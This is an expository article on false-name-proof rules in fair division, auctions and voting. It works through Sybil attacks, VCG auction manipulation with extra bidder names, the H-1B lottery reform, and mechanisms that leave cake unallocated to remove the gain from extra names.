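# False-name-proof division: sharing resources among value systems that can multiply their representatives

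## Equal shares per head and the gain from extra representatives

Fair division is the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how to split a resource, such as land, an inheritance or hours on a shared computer, among participants who may disagree about which parts are valuable. Under many of its rules, each of n participants can expect about 1/n of the resource. This works well only if each participant is a separate party, because a party that appears as several participants collects several shares. Economists call this false-name manipulation, and they call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using more than one name or by misreporting.

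### Standards for a fair division

The usual model is a cake, which Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, represent as the interval from 0 to 1. A piece is any finite set of subintervals. Each participant has a valuation, a function that assigns a value to every piece. Valuations are additive, so two separate pieces together are worth the sum of their values. They are also normalised so that everyone values the whole cake at exactly 1, which means nobody can get more by wanting cake more intensely than the others do. A value of 1/3 means that a piece is worth a third of the whole cake to that participant, but it doesn't measure how happy the participant is.

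The oldest standard is proportionality, which Hugo Steinhaus introduced in the 1940s (*Fair and Square*, 2017). It guarantees each of n participants at least 1/n of the whole by that participant's own valuation. If four heirs divide an estate, each must get land that she considers worth at least a quarter of the estate.

Envy-freeness guarantees that no participant prefers another's share to her own. A proportional division can still leave envy. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol divide a cake, and Ann values her own piece at 1/3 of the whole, Ben's at 2/3 and Carol's at nothing. Ann has her proportional share but envies Ben. Chen and colleagues point out that throwing away the entire cake is envy-free, since nobody has anything to envy, but not proportional. If the whole cake goes to the participants, envy-freeness does imply proportionality.

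Pareto efficiency rules out waste of this kind. A division is Pareto-efficient if no other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is inefficient to give the chocolate half to the person who likes only strawberries and the strawberry half to the person who likes only chocolate, because both would be better off if they swapped.

A division procedure is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting their valuation, whatever the others report. The procedure in which one person cuts and the other chooses is not strategy-proof. Chen and colleagues imagine a cutter who likes all of the cake equally and a chooser who wants only the cherry. An honest cut down the middle leaves the cutter with half. But if the cutter pretends that the cherry is worth as much as everything else and cuts the cherry off from the rest, the chooser takes the cherry and the cutter keeps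 nearly the whole cake.

Randomness can remove the reward for lying. Chen and colleagues describe a rule that cuts the cake into n pieces, each of which every participant values at exactly 1/n of the whole, and then hands the pieces out at random. Such a partition always exists, though they knew of no general method for finding one. A participant who lies may move the cuts but gains nothing, because a random one of the n pieces is still worth 1/n of the whole on average. The outcome is also proportional and envy-free. But the argument assumes that n is fixed, and a participant can increase n by using several names.

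### Representatives, principals and value systems

A *representative* is any participant that a division rule counts separately, such as an account, a delegate, a copy or a person. A *principal* is the party whose interests or values one or more representatives serve. A *value system* is a set of goals that determines which uses of resources are better, and many representatives may share one.

When two siblings divide a cake, representatives, principals and value systems coincide, which is why most of the literature uses the single word "agent". In larger cases they often differ. If a charity applies to a grant fund through twelve regional offices, the fund counts twelve representatives, but there is only one principal. If a rival charity with exactly the same aims also applies, it is a new principal with the same value system.

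One person can also have more than one value system. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, a paper on exchanges between people with different moral views, describes a man called Alex who wants to fly from Boston to Paris on holiday but worries about carbon emissions. Flying and paying to offset twice the carbon is better than staying at home, both for his own enjoyment and according to his moral view. Ord describes this as a kind of trade inside one person between "two different value systems". Two people can also have different value systems even when their principles sound the same. In another of the paper's examples, Mary and Susan both believe that people should give a special place to their own families. Mary's version favours Mary's family and Susan's favours Susan's, so they would spend a common fund differently and therefore have different value systems by the definition above.

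A rule that gives one share to each principal does not necessarily give one share to each value system, because two principals with identical goals would still receive two shares for those goals. Whether that is a defect or what fairness to two people requires is a separate dispute from the one about false names.

### What an extra name is worth

Suppose two principals, A and B, want the same resource and value every part of it equally. If each appears once, a proportional rule must give each of them at least 1/2, so each gets exactly 1/2. If A enters a second name, the rule must give each of the three names 1/3, so A gets 2/3 in total. Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, use this gain to prove that no proportional rule for dividing a cake can be false-name-proof.

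With k names for A and one for B, there are k + 1 participants. A's total is

k/(k + 1),

and B is left with 1/(k + 1). Three names bring A 3/4 of the resource, nine bring 9/10, and ninety-nine bring 99/100. A never gets quite everything, but can get as close as it likes.

The first extra names increase A's share proportionally more when there are many other participants. Against m others, A's total share rises from 1/(m + 1) with one name to k/(k + m) with k names. If there are 99 others, a second name nearly doubles A's share, from 1/100 to 2/101, whereas against B alone it increased A's share by only a third.

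Strategy-proofness does not protect against this, because every one of A's names can report A's true valuation. The random rule of Chen and colleagues removes any expected gain from lying about valuations, but A still ends up with k/(k + 1) under it. When tastes differ, A gets at least k/(k + 1), since each of its k names gets at least 1/(k + 1) by A's valuation. How much A gains from the extra names depends on how the tastes differ. If B wants only the cherry, A might have had nearly the whole cake under one name, so extra names would add little.

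B can respond in kind. If A uses a names and B uses b, A gets a/(a + b), and equal numbers restore the even split. But names usually cost something. Suppose each one costs a fraction c of the value of the resource, where c is small, and treat the number of names as continuous. A's net gain is then a/(a + b) − ca. A stops adding names when one more would bring in only what it costs, which happens where b/(a + b)² = c. The same reasoning applies to B, so a = b = 1/(4c). Each side then spends a quarter of the resource's value on names, so together they spend half of it to reach the division they would have had with one name each. This total doesn't depend on c, because when names cost less, each side uses proportionally more of them.

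### Lotteries do not help

A resource that is hard to split can instead be awarded whole by lottery. If the rule draws one name at random, A wins with probability k/(k + 1), so A's expected share is the same as under equal division per head. A gains from extra representatives whatever its attitude to risk, because with a single prize everyone prefers a better chance of winning. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, make the same observation about a voting rule that lets one randomly chosen voter decide, since anyone with several identifiers is more likely to be chosen.

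The United States ran something close to this experiment with its H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers up to an annual quota. From 2020, employers filed a short electronic registration for each worker they hoped to hire, and the immigration agency drew registrations at random. Any number of employers could register the same worker. For the 2024 fiscal year the agency received 758,994 eligible registrations, and 408,891 of them were for workers with more than one registration, according to the law firm Fragomen. The agency selected 14.6% of registrations. Assuming independent draws at that rate, two registrations gave a worker about a 27% chance of selection and five gave about 55%.

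Some of those workers surely had several real job offers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) nonetheless changed the lottery to draw workers instead of registrations, so each worker entered once no matter how many employers had applied. In the next lottery, the average was 1.06 registrations per worker, based on the figures in the law firm Constangy's *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations*. It had been about 1.7 the year before. The number of workers barely changed, from roughly 446,000 to 442,000, so nearly all of the drop in registrations came from fewer duplicates.

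The remedy depended on being able to tell workers apart, so the Department required a valid passport or travel document for each registration and allowed each worker to use only one document.

### Fake identities, hired delegates and real copies

Without something like a passport office, the problem is much harder. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed this for computer networks in 2002. Peer-to-peer systems often store the same data on several machines so that no single faulty machine can destroy it. This gives no protection if the several machines are really one machine using several names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur distinguishes the *entity*, which is the machine, from the *identities* it presents to others, and calls the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. Brian Zill suggested the term, which refers to Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman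 with multiple personalities. An earlier term was "pseudospoofing", according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. Conitzer and Yokoo treat false-name manipulation as a close relative of the Sybil attack.

Douceur argues that, without a trusted authority, two entities can directly prove that they are distinct only by performing a task that one of them could not perform alone. A network might, for instance, send every identity its own computational puzzle with a time limit. But an entity with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can solve ten puzzles and pass for ten participants. The puzzles must also go out to everybody at once, or one machine can solve them one after another and collect as many identities as it likes. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes the problem worse, since enough false identities can vouch for an unlimited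 number of others. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. A division rule that relies on puzzles for its head count therefore measures computing power rather than the number of participants.

An authority that checks identities can catch fakes, but it is much less useful against hired delegates, who are real people with their own entitlements. In *Eldred v. United States* (Eighth Circuit, 1919), a Nebraska rancher had fenced off large tracts of public land and received an order to take the fences down. He went to another county and recruited a large number of old soldiers to file homestead claims on the land. He chose their plots, put up the buildings, fed them while they pretended to live there, and paid each one $500 for his homestead once the title came through. The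 court upheld the cancellation of the titles and warned that otherwise there would be no limit to the public land a person could get through "dummy entrymen". Because nobody had forged an identity, the court had to look at the agreements and at where the money came from to see that there was one principal. Even that might fail in the example Tsuruta and colleagues give, where a research group short of computer time asks colleagues with no deadline to apply on its behalf, because a favour leaves no payment to trace.

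Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a digital mind, like other software, would be easy to copy exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. Such a copy need not be a fake or someone hired to take part. It might have interests of its own, although they leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Removing a copy from the list might therefore wrong someone, unlike removing a fake account.

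### Dividing the reachable universe

The ease of making representatives matters most where the resource is largest, and the largest resource anybody has proposed to divide is the part of the universe that people or their successors could reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away, even at the speed of light. There are about 20 billion galaxies within that radius. If two principals with one name each divided them equally per head, and all galaxies were equally valuable, either principal could gain some 3.3 billion galaxies by adding a single name. A principal with a thousand names would leave a rival with one name about 20 million. Almost any amount of resources spent on making a representative would be small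 by comparison, and a principal who could run copies of a mind would have both the means and the motive to make a great many. By Ord's estimate, waiting a million years to set out would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, so there is time to settle the rule first.

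## False-name-proofness in auctions and elections

Economists first studied the use of extra names in online auctions, where anyone with two e-mail addresses can bid twice. An organiser could try to catch such bidders, or could choose a rule under which using a second name never benefits a bidder. Under such a rule, the organiser need not know who is behind which name.

### The definition

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give each bidder a private set of names. A bidder may enter any report under each name or leave it unused, but cannot use another real bidder's names. In their model, an auction is false-name-proof if every bidder's dominant strategy is to report the true valuation under one name and leave the others unused. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other participants do.

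In symbols, suppose principal i has m names and the true valuation θ. Write 0 for an unused name, r for the reports under everybody else's names, and u for the total value to i of what all of i's names receive, minus everything they pay. The rule is false-name-proof if

u(θ, 0, …, 0; r) ≥ u(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ; r)

for every principal i, every set of reports s₁ to sₘ and every r.

False-name-proofness implies strategy-proofness, because the alternatives on the right-hand side of the inequality include a lie under a single name, (s₁, 0, …, 0), which therefore does no better than the truth. Todo, Mouri and colleagues (2012) point out in *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms* that the two definitions are identical if each bidder has only one name. With more names, the converse fails, since the random cake-cutting rule in the previous section removes the gain from lying but still rewards extra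 names. The right-hand side also includes leaving every name unused, which brings zero, so an honest bidder is never worse off for taking part.

Economists have since applied the same definition to other problems, including cake cutting and sharing the profits of joint work using a formula called the Shapley value.

### How a VCG auction rewards a second name

In a second-price auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true value, because a winner's own bid has no effect on the price. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends this idea to several items that bidders may want in combination. Each bidder states a value for every bundle of items. The auctioneer then finds the allocation with the highest total stated value and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the others. This loss is the highest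 total value the others could have had without the winner, minus the value they actually get.

Suppose two adjoining plots of land are for sale. B wants to build a factory that needs both, so B bids 8 for the pair and nothing for either plot alone. A values the north plot at 6, the south plot at 5 and the two together at 11. If A bids honestly under one name, A wins both plots, because 11 is more than 8. A pays 8, the value B would have received if A had not taken part, and comes out 3 ahead.

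Now suppose A enters two names, one bidding 6 for the north plot and the other bidding 5 for the south plot. Together they still outbid B.

- Without the north bidder, the best use of the land would be to give both plots to B, for a value of 8. With the north bidder present, the others get 5, which is the south bidder's value. The north bidder therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3.
- Without the south bidder, the best total would again be 8. With the south bidder present, the others get 6, so the south bidder pays 8 − 6 = 2.

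A gets the same land for 5 instead of 8. B still loses 8, but the value each name gets from the sale reduces the other name's charge, and A gets that value too.

Bidding under two names can also give the land to a bidder who values it less. Suppose A needed both plots and valued the pair at only 7. An honest A would lose to B, who values the pair at 8. But if A used two names, each bidding 7 for one plot, both would win and each would pay 8 − 7 = 1, so A would get both plots for 2. Conitzer and Yokoo give a similar example, in which a bidder with a value of $80 pays $40 and beats a bidder with a value of $100.

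A bidder can also abandon a false name after it wins, so that it never pays. Suppose B still bids 8 for the pair, C bids 3 for the north plot, and A wants only the south plot, which is worth 2 to A. Honest bids from A and C total 5, so B wins. But A can bid 8 for the north plot under one name and 5 for the south plot under another. Both names win, and the north bidder owes 3 while the south bidder owes nothing. A then abandons the north bidder's e-mail account and keeps the south plot for free. Guo and Conitzer (2012) study this stronger manipulation in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, most but not all of the standard false-name-proof auctions withstand it.

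### No efficient auction is false-name-proof

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items is always Pareto-efficient, which in an auction means that the items go where their total value is highest. Changing the VCG auction's price formula therefore cannot make it false-name-proof without losing efficiency in some cases. Their proof compares a few situations and works with B's bid of 8 for both plots.

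Suppose first that two separate people each want one plot and value it at 6. Efficiency requires the auctioneer to sell to them, since 12 is more than 8. Neither can pay more than 2. If an honest report of 6 led to a higher price, the bidder would instead report a value just above 2. That report would still win, because adding it to the other person's 6 gives more than 8, and the auctioneer cannot charge a bidder more than the reported value.

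Next, suppose one principal values each plot at 6 and the pair at 12. This principal could pose as the two separate people and pay at most 4 in total, so a false-name-proof auction must also charge it at most 4 when it bids under one name.

Finally, suppose the principal values each plot at only 3 and the pair at 6. Efficiency now requires that B win. But the principal can claim to value each plot at 6 and the pair at 12, win both plots for at most 4, and gain at least 2 by lying. The auction is therefore not strategy-proof, so it cannot be false-name-proof either.

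The argument relies on the condition that nobody pays more than the items are worth to them. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo include this condition when they restate the conflict in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*.

There is a large class of cases in which the VCG auction is safe. Let U(Y) be the highest total value that a set of bidders Y can get from the items. Yokoo and colleagues call U concave if a newcomer adds no more to a large set of bidders than to a smaller set within it. If A uses names 1 and 2 against the other bidders Y, the two names together pay

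U(Y + 1) + U(Y + 2) − U(Y) − U(Y + 1 + 2)

more than A would pay under one name. Concavity guarantees that this is never negative. In the example with the two plots it is 8 + 8 − 8 − 11 = −3, which is exactly what A saved. Either name alone adds nothing to the total, because B still outbids it, but once one of them is there the other adds 3.

Concavity fails here because B needs the plots together. If B instead valued each plot separately at 4, A would pay 8 under one name and 4 + 4 = 8 under two. More generally, concavity holds when no bidder stops wanting one item because another has become more expensive. Identical items satisfy this if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Both the true and the reported valuations have to meet the condition. Conitzer and Yokoo think the result is of limited use in practice, since people often hold combinatorial auctions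 because some items are worth more together.

### What safe auctions give up

The simplest false-name-proof auction, which Conitzer and Yokoo call the Set mechanism, sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. A principal can't gain by submitting a second bid, because there is only one winner and the extra bid can only raise the price. But if m people each want a different item and value it at just under 8, while B bids 8 for all of them, B gets everything, even though giving each person their item would produce almost m times as much value. In the worst case, the Set mechanism achieves only 1/m of the highest possible total value.

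Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, show that other auctions cannot do much better. For m items, they prove that no deterministic false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than

2/(m + 1)

of the highest possible total, subject to two conditions. Prices may not depend on how the items are labelled. And a bidder who wins everything must still win everything when the auctioneer adds an item that nobody else wants. With two items the limit is 2/3, and with nineteen it is 1/10.

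The two-plot example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose B bids 8 for the pair, A wants only the north plot and values it at 7.9, and C wants only the south plot and values it at 3.9. The best allocation gives A and C a plot each, for a total value of 11.8. But if C could win by bidding 3.9, C would still pay at most 3.9 after raising the bid to 7.9. Since labels don't matter, A would then also pay at most 3.9 for the north plot. If C were absent and B would otherwise win, A could invent a south bidder who bids 7.9, buy both plots for at most 7.8, and still gain from the north plot alone. To prevent this, the auctioneer has to reject C even when C is real. A cannot win alone either, because A could then win in C's absence by inventing a losing C. So B gets both plots, for a total value of 8 instead of 11.8. As A's and C's bids approach 8 and 4, the ratio of the achieved value to the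 best possible value approaches 2/3.

Iwasaki and colleagues also design an auction that reaches the limit if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. In the original example, each of A's two names would pay half of B's bid, 4 + 4 = 8, which is what A would pay for the pair under one name. The drawback is that the auctioneer never sells to more than two bidders, so other items may go unsold. For bidders with more complicated preferences, the best guarantee the paper reports is still the Set mechanism's 1/m.

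These are worst cases, and an ordinary sale may lose much less. It is also easy to misjudge whether an auction is false-name-proof. Todo's *Mechanism Design with Uncertainty* describes an exact test, which requires that the lowest winning bid for a bundle under one name not exceed the sum of the lowest winning bids for its parts under several names. Using this test, Todo and colleagues found that two published auctions researchers had believed to be false-name-proof were not.

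### Why elections have to stop counting

Auctions can use prices to discourage extra names. Voters usually pay nothing, so the designer of an election has far fewer ways to do this. Under majority rule, someone outvoted two to one can win by casting two more votes under false names.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) requires a voting rule to have three properties. It must treat all options alike (neutrality), nobody may do better by staying away (participation), and nobody may do better by casting additional votes, whether or not these match the voter's real opinion. Together, these properties also make it pointless to cast a single dishonest vote. A voter who has cast one does at least as well by adding an honest vote, because of participation, and at least as well again by then removing the dishonest vote, because additional votes never help.

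Conitzer finds every rule with these properties, including rules that use chance. With some fixed probability k, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If everyone who voted prefers the same one, that option wins. If they disagree, a fair coin decides between the two.

With only two options, X and Y, a majority therefore has no effect unless it is unanimous. If all the votes are for X, then X wins with probability 1 − k/2, which is 1 when k is zero. A single vote for Y lowers this to exactly 1/2, so a vote of 100 to 1 gives the same odds as a vote of 1 to 1. A unanimous favourite is less likely to win when there are more options. With ten, it wins with probability at most 1/5, the chance that it is among the two options drawn.

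Let p(x, y) be the probability that X wins with x votes for X and y votes for Y, and suppose that X already has at least one supporter. Participation requires that a new supporter's vote not hurt X, so p(x + 1, y) ≥ p(x, y). But an existing supporter could have cast the same extra vote, and false-name-proofness requires that this not help X, so p(x + 1, y) ≤ p(x, y). The two probabilities are therefore equal, and the same holds for extra votes for Y. It follows that p(100, 1) = p(1, 1), which is 1/2 by neutrality. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, use this argument to show that, in rules without chance, a duplicate vote can never change the result.

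The ballots are the same whether a hundred people agree or one person votes a hundred times, so a rule that depends only on ballots must give the same result in both cases. The result of a false-name-proof election can therefore depend on which opinions appear, but not on how many people hold them.

A designer who gives up neutrality has more rules to choose from. A committee could keep the status quo unless everyone votes to change it, or make the change if even one person votes for it. Both rules are deterministic, and a voter gains nothing from casting extra votes under either. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on groups that choose which of several proposals to adopt, where each voter's view of one proposal doesn't depend on the others. If the rule must be strategy-proof and false-name-proof, and must leave every combination of proposals possible, then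 each proposal must require either one vote or all of them, because any threshold in between would require counting votes.

Defaults also appear when the options lie along a line and each voter prefers options closer to a personal ideal. Todo reports that the false-name-proof rules in this setting keep a default chosen in advance unless moving away from it would suit every voter. For example, if the default budget is 20, the rule may move to 22 when the voters want 22 and 30, but it stays at 20 when they want 15 and 30. Whoever picks the default therefore has much of the power that the majority would otherwise have.

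### Charging for extra names

All of this assumes that names are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each voter casts one vote for free and that each further vote costs c, where a voter's gain from winning is 1. When both options have some votes and X is ahead, their rule lets X win with probability

½ + c × (X's lead),

up to a maximum of 1. A further vote raises the probability by at most c, so it never repays its cost. They prove that no other neutral false-name-proof rule with participation gives the leading option a better chance at any vote count. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives X a 65% chance, a lead of three gives 95%, and a lead of four settles the matter.

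The coin matters only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). Such close results become rarer as the electorate grows, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1. With free names, by contrast, a growing electorate makes a coin flip almost inevitable.

But c is the cost of a name as a fraction of what victory is worth to the voter. If that fraction is a billionth, an option needs a lead of 500 million votes to be sure of winning. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) makes clear that the rule must also use the lowest cost any participant might face. The principal who can create names most cheaply therefore limits how much everyone else's votes can count.

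Their 2014 paper also covers bulk discounts. Suppose that the first extra name costs 0.2 and all further names are free. By their formula, an option with two votes and an option with a thousand each win with probability one half, because anyone who has paid for a second vote could have cast the other 998 for free. Anything that is expensive to set up and cheap to copy will have roughly this pattern of costs.

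Fees work much less well against a large group with a common goal than against one person acting alone, because voters who agree can split the cost of an extra vote. At two votes each and c = 0.15, an extra vote raises X's chance from 50% to 65%. If X's two supporters split the cost, each pays 0.075 for a gain of 0.15. To remove this incentive as well, Wagman and Conitzer let an extra vote raise the probability by only c/k once an option has k votes. The outcome then depends much less on which option has the majority. If c is 0.1 and each option has the support of at least a third of a very large electorate, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time.

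### Checking only some names

An organiser who can verify identities doesn't have to verify all of them. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes collecting the votes or bids first and then requesting identification for only some of the names. A principal with several names can answer for just one of them. The organiser removes any name for which no one responds, and starts again with those that remain.

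Suppose X leads Y by 60 votes to 40. The organiser asks 41 of X's voters for identification and declares X the winner if they all respond. The organiser need not check Y's voters, because X's 41 verified votes exceed Y's total. In general, the organiser must find every group of names that could belong to one principal who gains by using several, and check at least two names in each group. Here, a single principal would need at least 21 of X's votes to have changed the result. Only 19 of X's votes go unchecked, so any 21 include at least two checked ones.

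The method also works on the land auction. If the auctioneer asks A's two names for identification, A can answer for only one. The remaining bid, 6 or 5, loses to B's 8, and A gets nothing instead of the gain of 3 from bidding honestly.

When asking for documents is impractical, the organiser may be able to use information about who is connected to whom. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method for social networks that starts from accounts the organiser trusts. A cheat can link fake accounts to one another but has trouble persuading strangers to link to them, so the fakes are connected to the rest of the network only through the cheat's own account. The organiser excludes every account that could be cut off from the trusted ones by removing some k accounts, where k is the largest number of people who might plausibly conspire. Real people with few connections also lose their vote, and a larger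 k excludes more of them.

Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, consider elections whose organisers can limit false names but not prevent them. They argue that the organisers would also want a statistical way to judge whether the result was correct.

### Recruits who pass every check

Recruiting real people gets around identity checks here too. In the land auction, A could ask a cousin to bid 5 for the south plot and hand it over afterwards. Both bidders would have valid passports, and A would still save 3, minus anything A pays the cousin. Todo and colleagues raise this objection to the idea that credit cards or social security numbers would solve the problem.

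Conitzer and Yokoo classify the use of a willing accomplice as collusion, which their verification scheme does not try to prevent. Todo and colleagues regard false-name manipulation as a restricted kind of collusion, in which the helpers had no interest in taking part until someone offered them a small payment. Their view seems more useful here because the cousin's bid has the same effect on the auction as another false name, so a false-name-proof rule makes it unprofitable without anyone having to discover the arrangement. A rule that relies on a cost per name can also work, provided that c is no higher than the price of the cheapest recruit.

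The protection ends when the helpers have interests of their own. Yokoo and colleagues give an example in which the VCG auction is false-name-proof but two real bidders can still cheat together. Applied to the two plots, one bidder values north at 10, south at 9 and both at 18, and the other values north at 9, south at 10 and both at 18. If they are honest, each wins the preferred plot, pays 8 and gains 2. If each pretends to want only that plot, each pays nothing and gains 10. Economists call a rule that prevents such joint deviations group-strategy-proof. A false-name-proof rule need not be group-strategy-proof, and a group-strategy-proof rule need not be false-name-proof. The old soldiers in the Nebraska homestead case were more like these two bidders than like the cousin, because each of them had an entitlement of his own to sell.

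## Cake cutting that does not reward extra names

An auctioneer can charge for extra bids, and an election organiser can ignore how many people hold each opinion. But someone who divides a resource without payments can only change how much each name receives. In the first study of false names in cake cutting, Tsuruta and colleagues designed a rule under which nobody gains by using extra names. It does this by leaving part of the cake unallocated, and that part grows quickly with the number of participants.

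### The model

Each participant wants certain parts of the cake, which together make up their reference piece, and values equal lengths of it equally. The rest of the cake is worth nothing to them. If Carol's reference piece has a length of 0.8 and she receives a length of 0.2 from it, her utility is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Economists call such valuations piecewise uniform.

Each name submits a reference piece, and the rule then chooses a division, possibly at random. False-name-proofness applies to what a principal's names receive on average over the random draws. Envy-freeness is stricter because it must hold for every draw.

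These simple valuations let us study extra names separately from lying. With more complicated valuations, preventing lying can rule out fairness even when nobody uses extra names. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) prove in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that when participants can value some parts of the cake more than others, no deterministic strategy-proof rule is proportional, even if there are only two participants and the rule may throw cake away.

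### Two impossibility results

The first result, described earlier, is that no false-name-proof rule is proportional. When A and B both want the whole cake, a proportional rule gives each of them 1/2, but A can raise its share to 2/3 by adding one false name. The same argument applies to randomized rules that give each name 1/n only on average.

Envy-freeness alone is easier to satisfy, since a rule that gives nobody anything is both envy-free and false-name-proof. The second result shows that no rule with both properties can also be Pareto-efficient. If A and B both want the whole cake, their pieces must be equally long, or the one with the shorter piece would envy the other. Efficiency also requires that no cake be left over, since giving it to A would help A and hurt nobody. Each therefore gets 1/2. With three names, each would get 1/3, so A can again get 2/3 by adding a false name.

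Any two of the three properties are compatible. Dividing everything equally per head is efficient and envy-free but rewards extra names. Another rule serves participants in the order they logged in and lets each take everything they want from what remains. This is efficient and false-name-proof, because a participant has already taken everything they want under their first name and gains nothing from a second. But the first participant may take the whole cake, and the rule works only if nobody can tamper with the log-in times. Tsuruta and colleagues keep envy-freeness and false-name-proofness and give up efficiency.

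### Halving the share for each extra name

Mechanism 1 first cuts the cake wherever a participant's reference piece begins or ends, so each participant wants either all of an interval or none of it. If t names claim an interval, the rule cuts it into 2^(t − 1) equal parts and gives each claimant one of them at random. A lone claimant gets the whole interval, and two claimants get half each. Three get a quarter each, and nobody gets the remaining quarter.

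Suppose that t names claim an interval, one of them A's, and A adds m more. A's names then collect

(m + 1)/2^(t − 1 + m)

of the interval in total. Since m + 1 is never more than 2^m, this is never more than the 1/2^(t − 1) that A would get with one name. The first extra name leaves A's total unchanged, a second reduces it by a quarter, and a third cuts it in half.

The random assignment removes the gain from exaggerating. Suppose A wants only the left half of the cake and B wants all of it. If A is honest, A gets half of the left half, for a utility of 1/2. If A claims to want the whole cake, A gets either the left half (utility 1) or the right half (utility 0). A's average utility is still 1/2, although a participant who enjoys gambling might prefer to lie.

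In the paper's example, three claimants want time on a computer that is free for ten hours. A wants all ten, B wants hours 3 to 6 and 7 to 10, and C wants everything after hour 2.

- Only A wants the first two hours, so A gets both.
- A and C both want the hour from 2 to 3 and the hour from 6 to 7, and they get 30 minutes each from each hour.
- All three want the two remaining blocks of three hours. Each claimant gets 45 minutes of each block, and 45 minutes of each block go unused.

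A gets four and a half hours, B one and a half and C two and a half, while the computer is idle for an hour and a half. B gets a quarter of what B wanted, less than the third that proportionality requires.

If B enters a second name, each of the four names gets only 22.5 minutes of each three-hour block. B still has an hour and a half in total, but A and C each lose 45 minutes, and the idle time doubles to three hours. B has no reason to do this if it cares only about its own hours. But a participant who wants to harm a rival can do so without losing any time, because false-name-proofness only requires that an extra name bring no gain.

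### How much of the cake nobody gets

Mechanism 1 hands out any part of the cake that only one or two names want. The loss is greatest when all n names want everything, because each gets 1/2^(n − 1) and the total is

n/2^(n − 1).

| Names that want everything | Share of each name | Total for all names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 31% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2% |
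| 20 | 1/524,288 | 0.004% |

No rule that is envy-free and false-name-proof can guarantee a larger total. If everyone wants the whole cake, envy-freeness requires equal shares. Let s(n) be the share of each name when there are n of them. One of the n participants could add a name and collect two shares of s(n + 1), so false-name-proofness requires

2 × s(n + 1) ≤ s(n).

A lone participant gets at most 1, so two get at most 1/2 each, three at most 1/4 each, and n at most 1/2^(n − 1) each.

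Preventing lies sacrifices much less of participants' utility than preventing extra names. Bu and colleagues cite a strategy-proof rule for dividing several uniform goods that guarantees each participant at least 1/e, or about 37%, of what they would get in the division that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. That fraction does not shrink as more people take part.

Tsuruta and colleagues did not know whether a false-name-proof rule could hand out more of the cake if it did not have to be envy-free. Todo, a coauthor, listed only the original results in an overview five years later. But Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, derive the same limit from symmetry, which requires only that names with identical reports get equal shares on average.

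The limit holds even without symmetry. Suppose three names want everything and receive average shares of a, b and c. If only the first two were present, the first could add the third name and collect a + c, so its honest share must be at least a + c. Likewise, the second name's honest share must be at least b + c. Together they cannot receive more than the whole cake, so a + b + 2c ≤ 1. The other two pairs give a + 2b + c ≤ 1 and 2a + b + c ≤ 1. Adding all three inequalities shows that a + b + c is at most 3/4. The same averaging gives a limit of n/2^(n − 1) for n names. The limit therefore applies to every rule that uses only names and reports, provided a principal can adopt any unused name. The log-in rule avoids it by using arrival times.

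A second open question is whether some rule could improve on Mechanism 1 in less extreme cases. A false-name-proof rule that never makes anyone worse off than Mechanism 1 does can never make anyone better off either. Take any two names, and suppose one principal wants everything that either of them claims. Under Mechanism 1, this principal would get as much with one name as the two names get together. If a new rule gave the two names more, it would also have to give the single name more, or the principal would gain by splitting. Any improvement for n names would thus require an improvement for n − 1 names, and eventually for a lone name, which already gets everything it wants. Tsuruta and colleagues define an improvement more loosely, allowing some participants to lose in some cases as long as others gain, and whether such an improvement exists remains open.

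### A rule for any tastes

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also drop the restriction to piecewise uniform valuations. Their rule starts like the random rule of Chen and colleagues, with n pieces that every participant values at exactly 1/n. With probability n/2^(n − 1), it hands out the pieces at random, one to each participant. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Each name's average share is 1/2^(n − 1), whatever valuation is reported, so neither lies nor extra names help.

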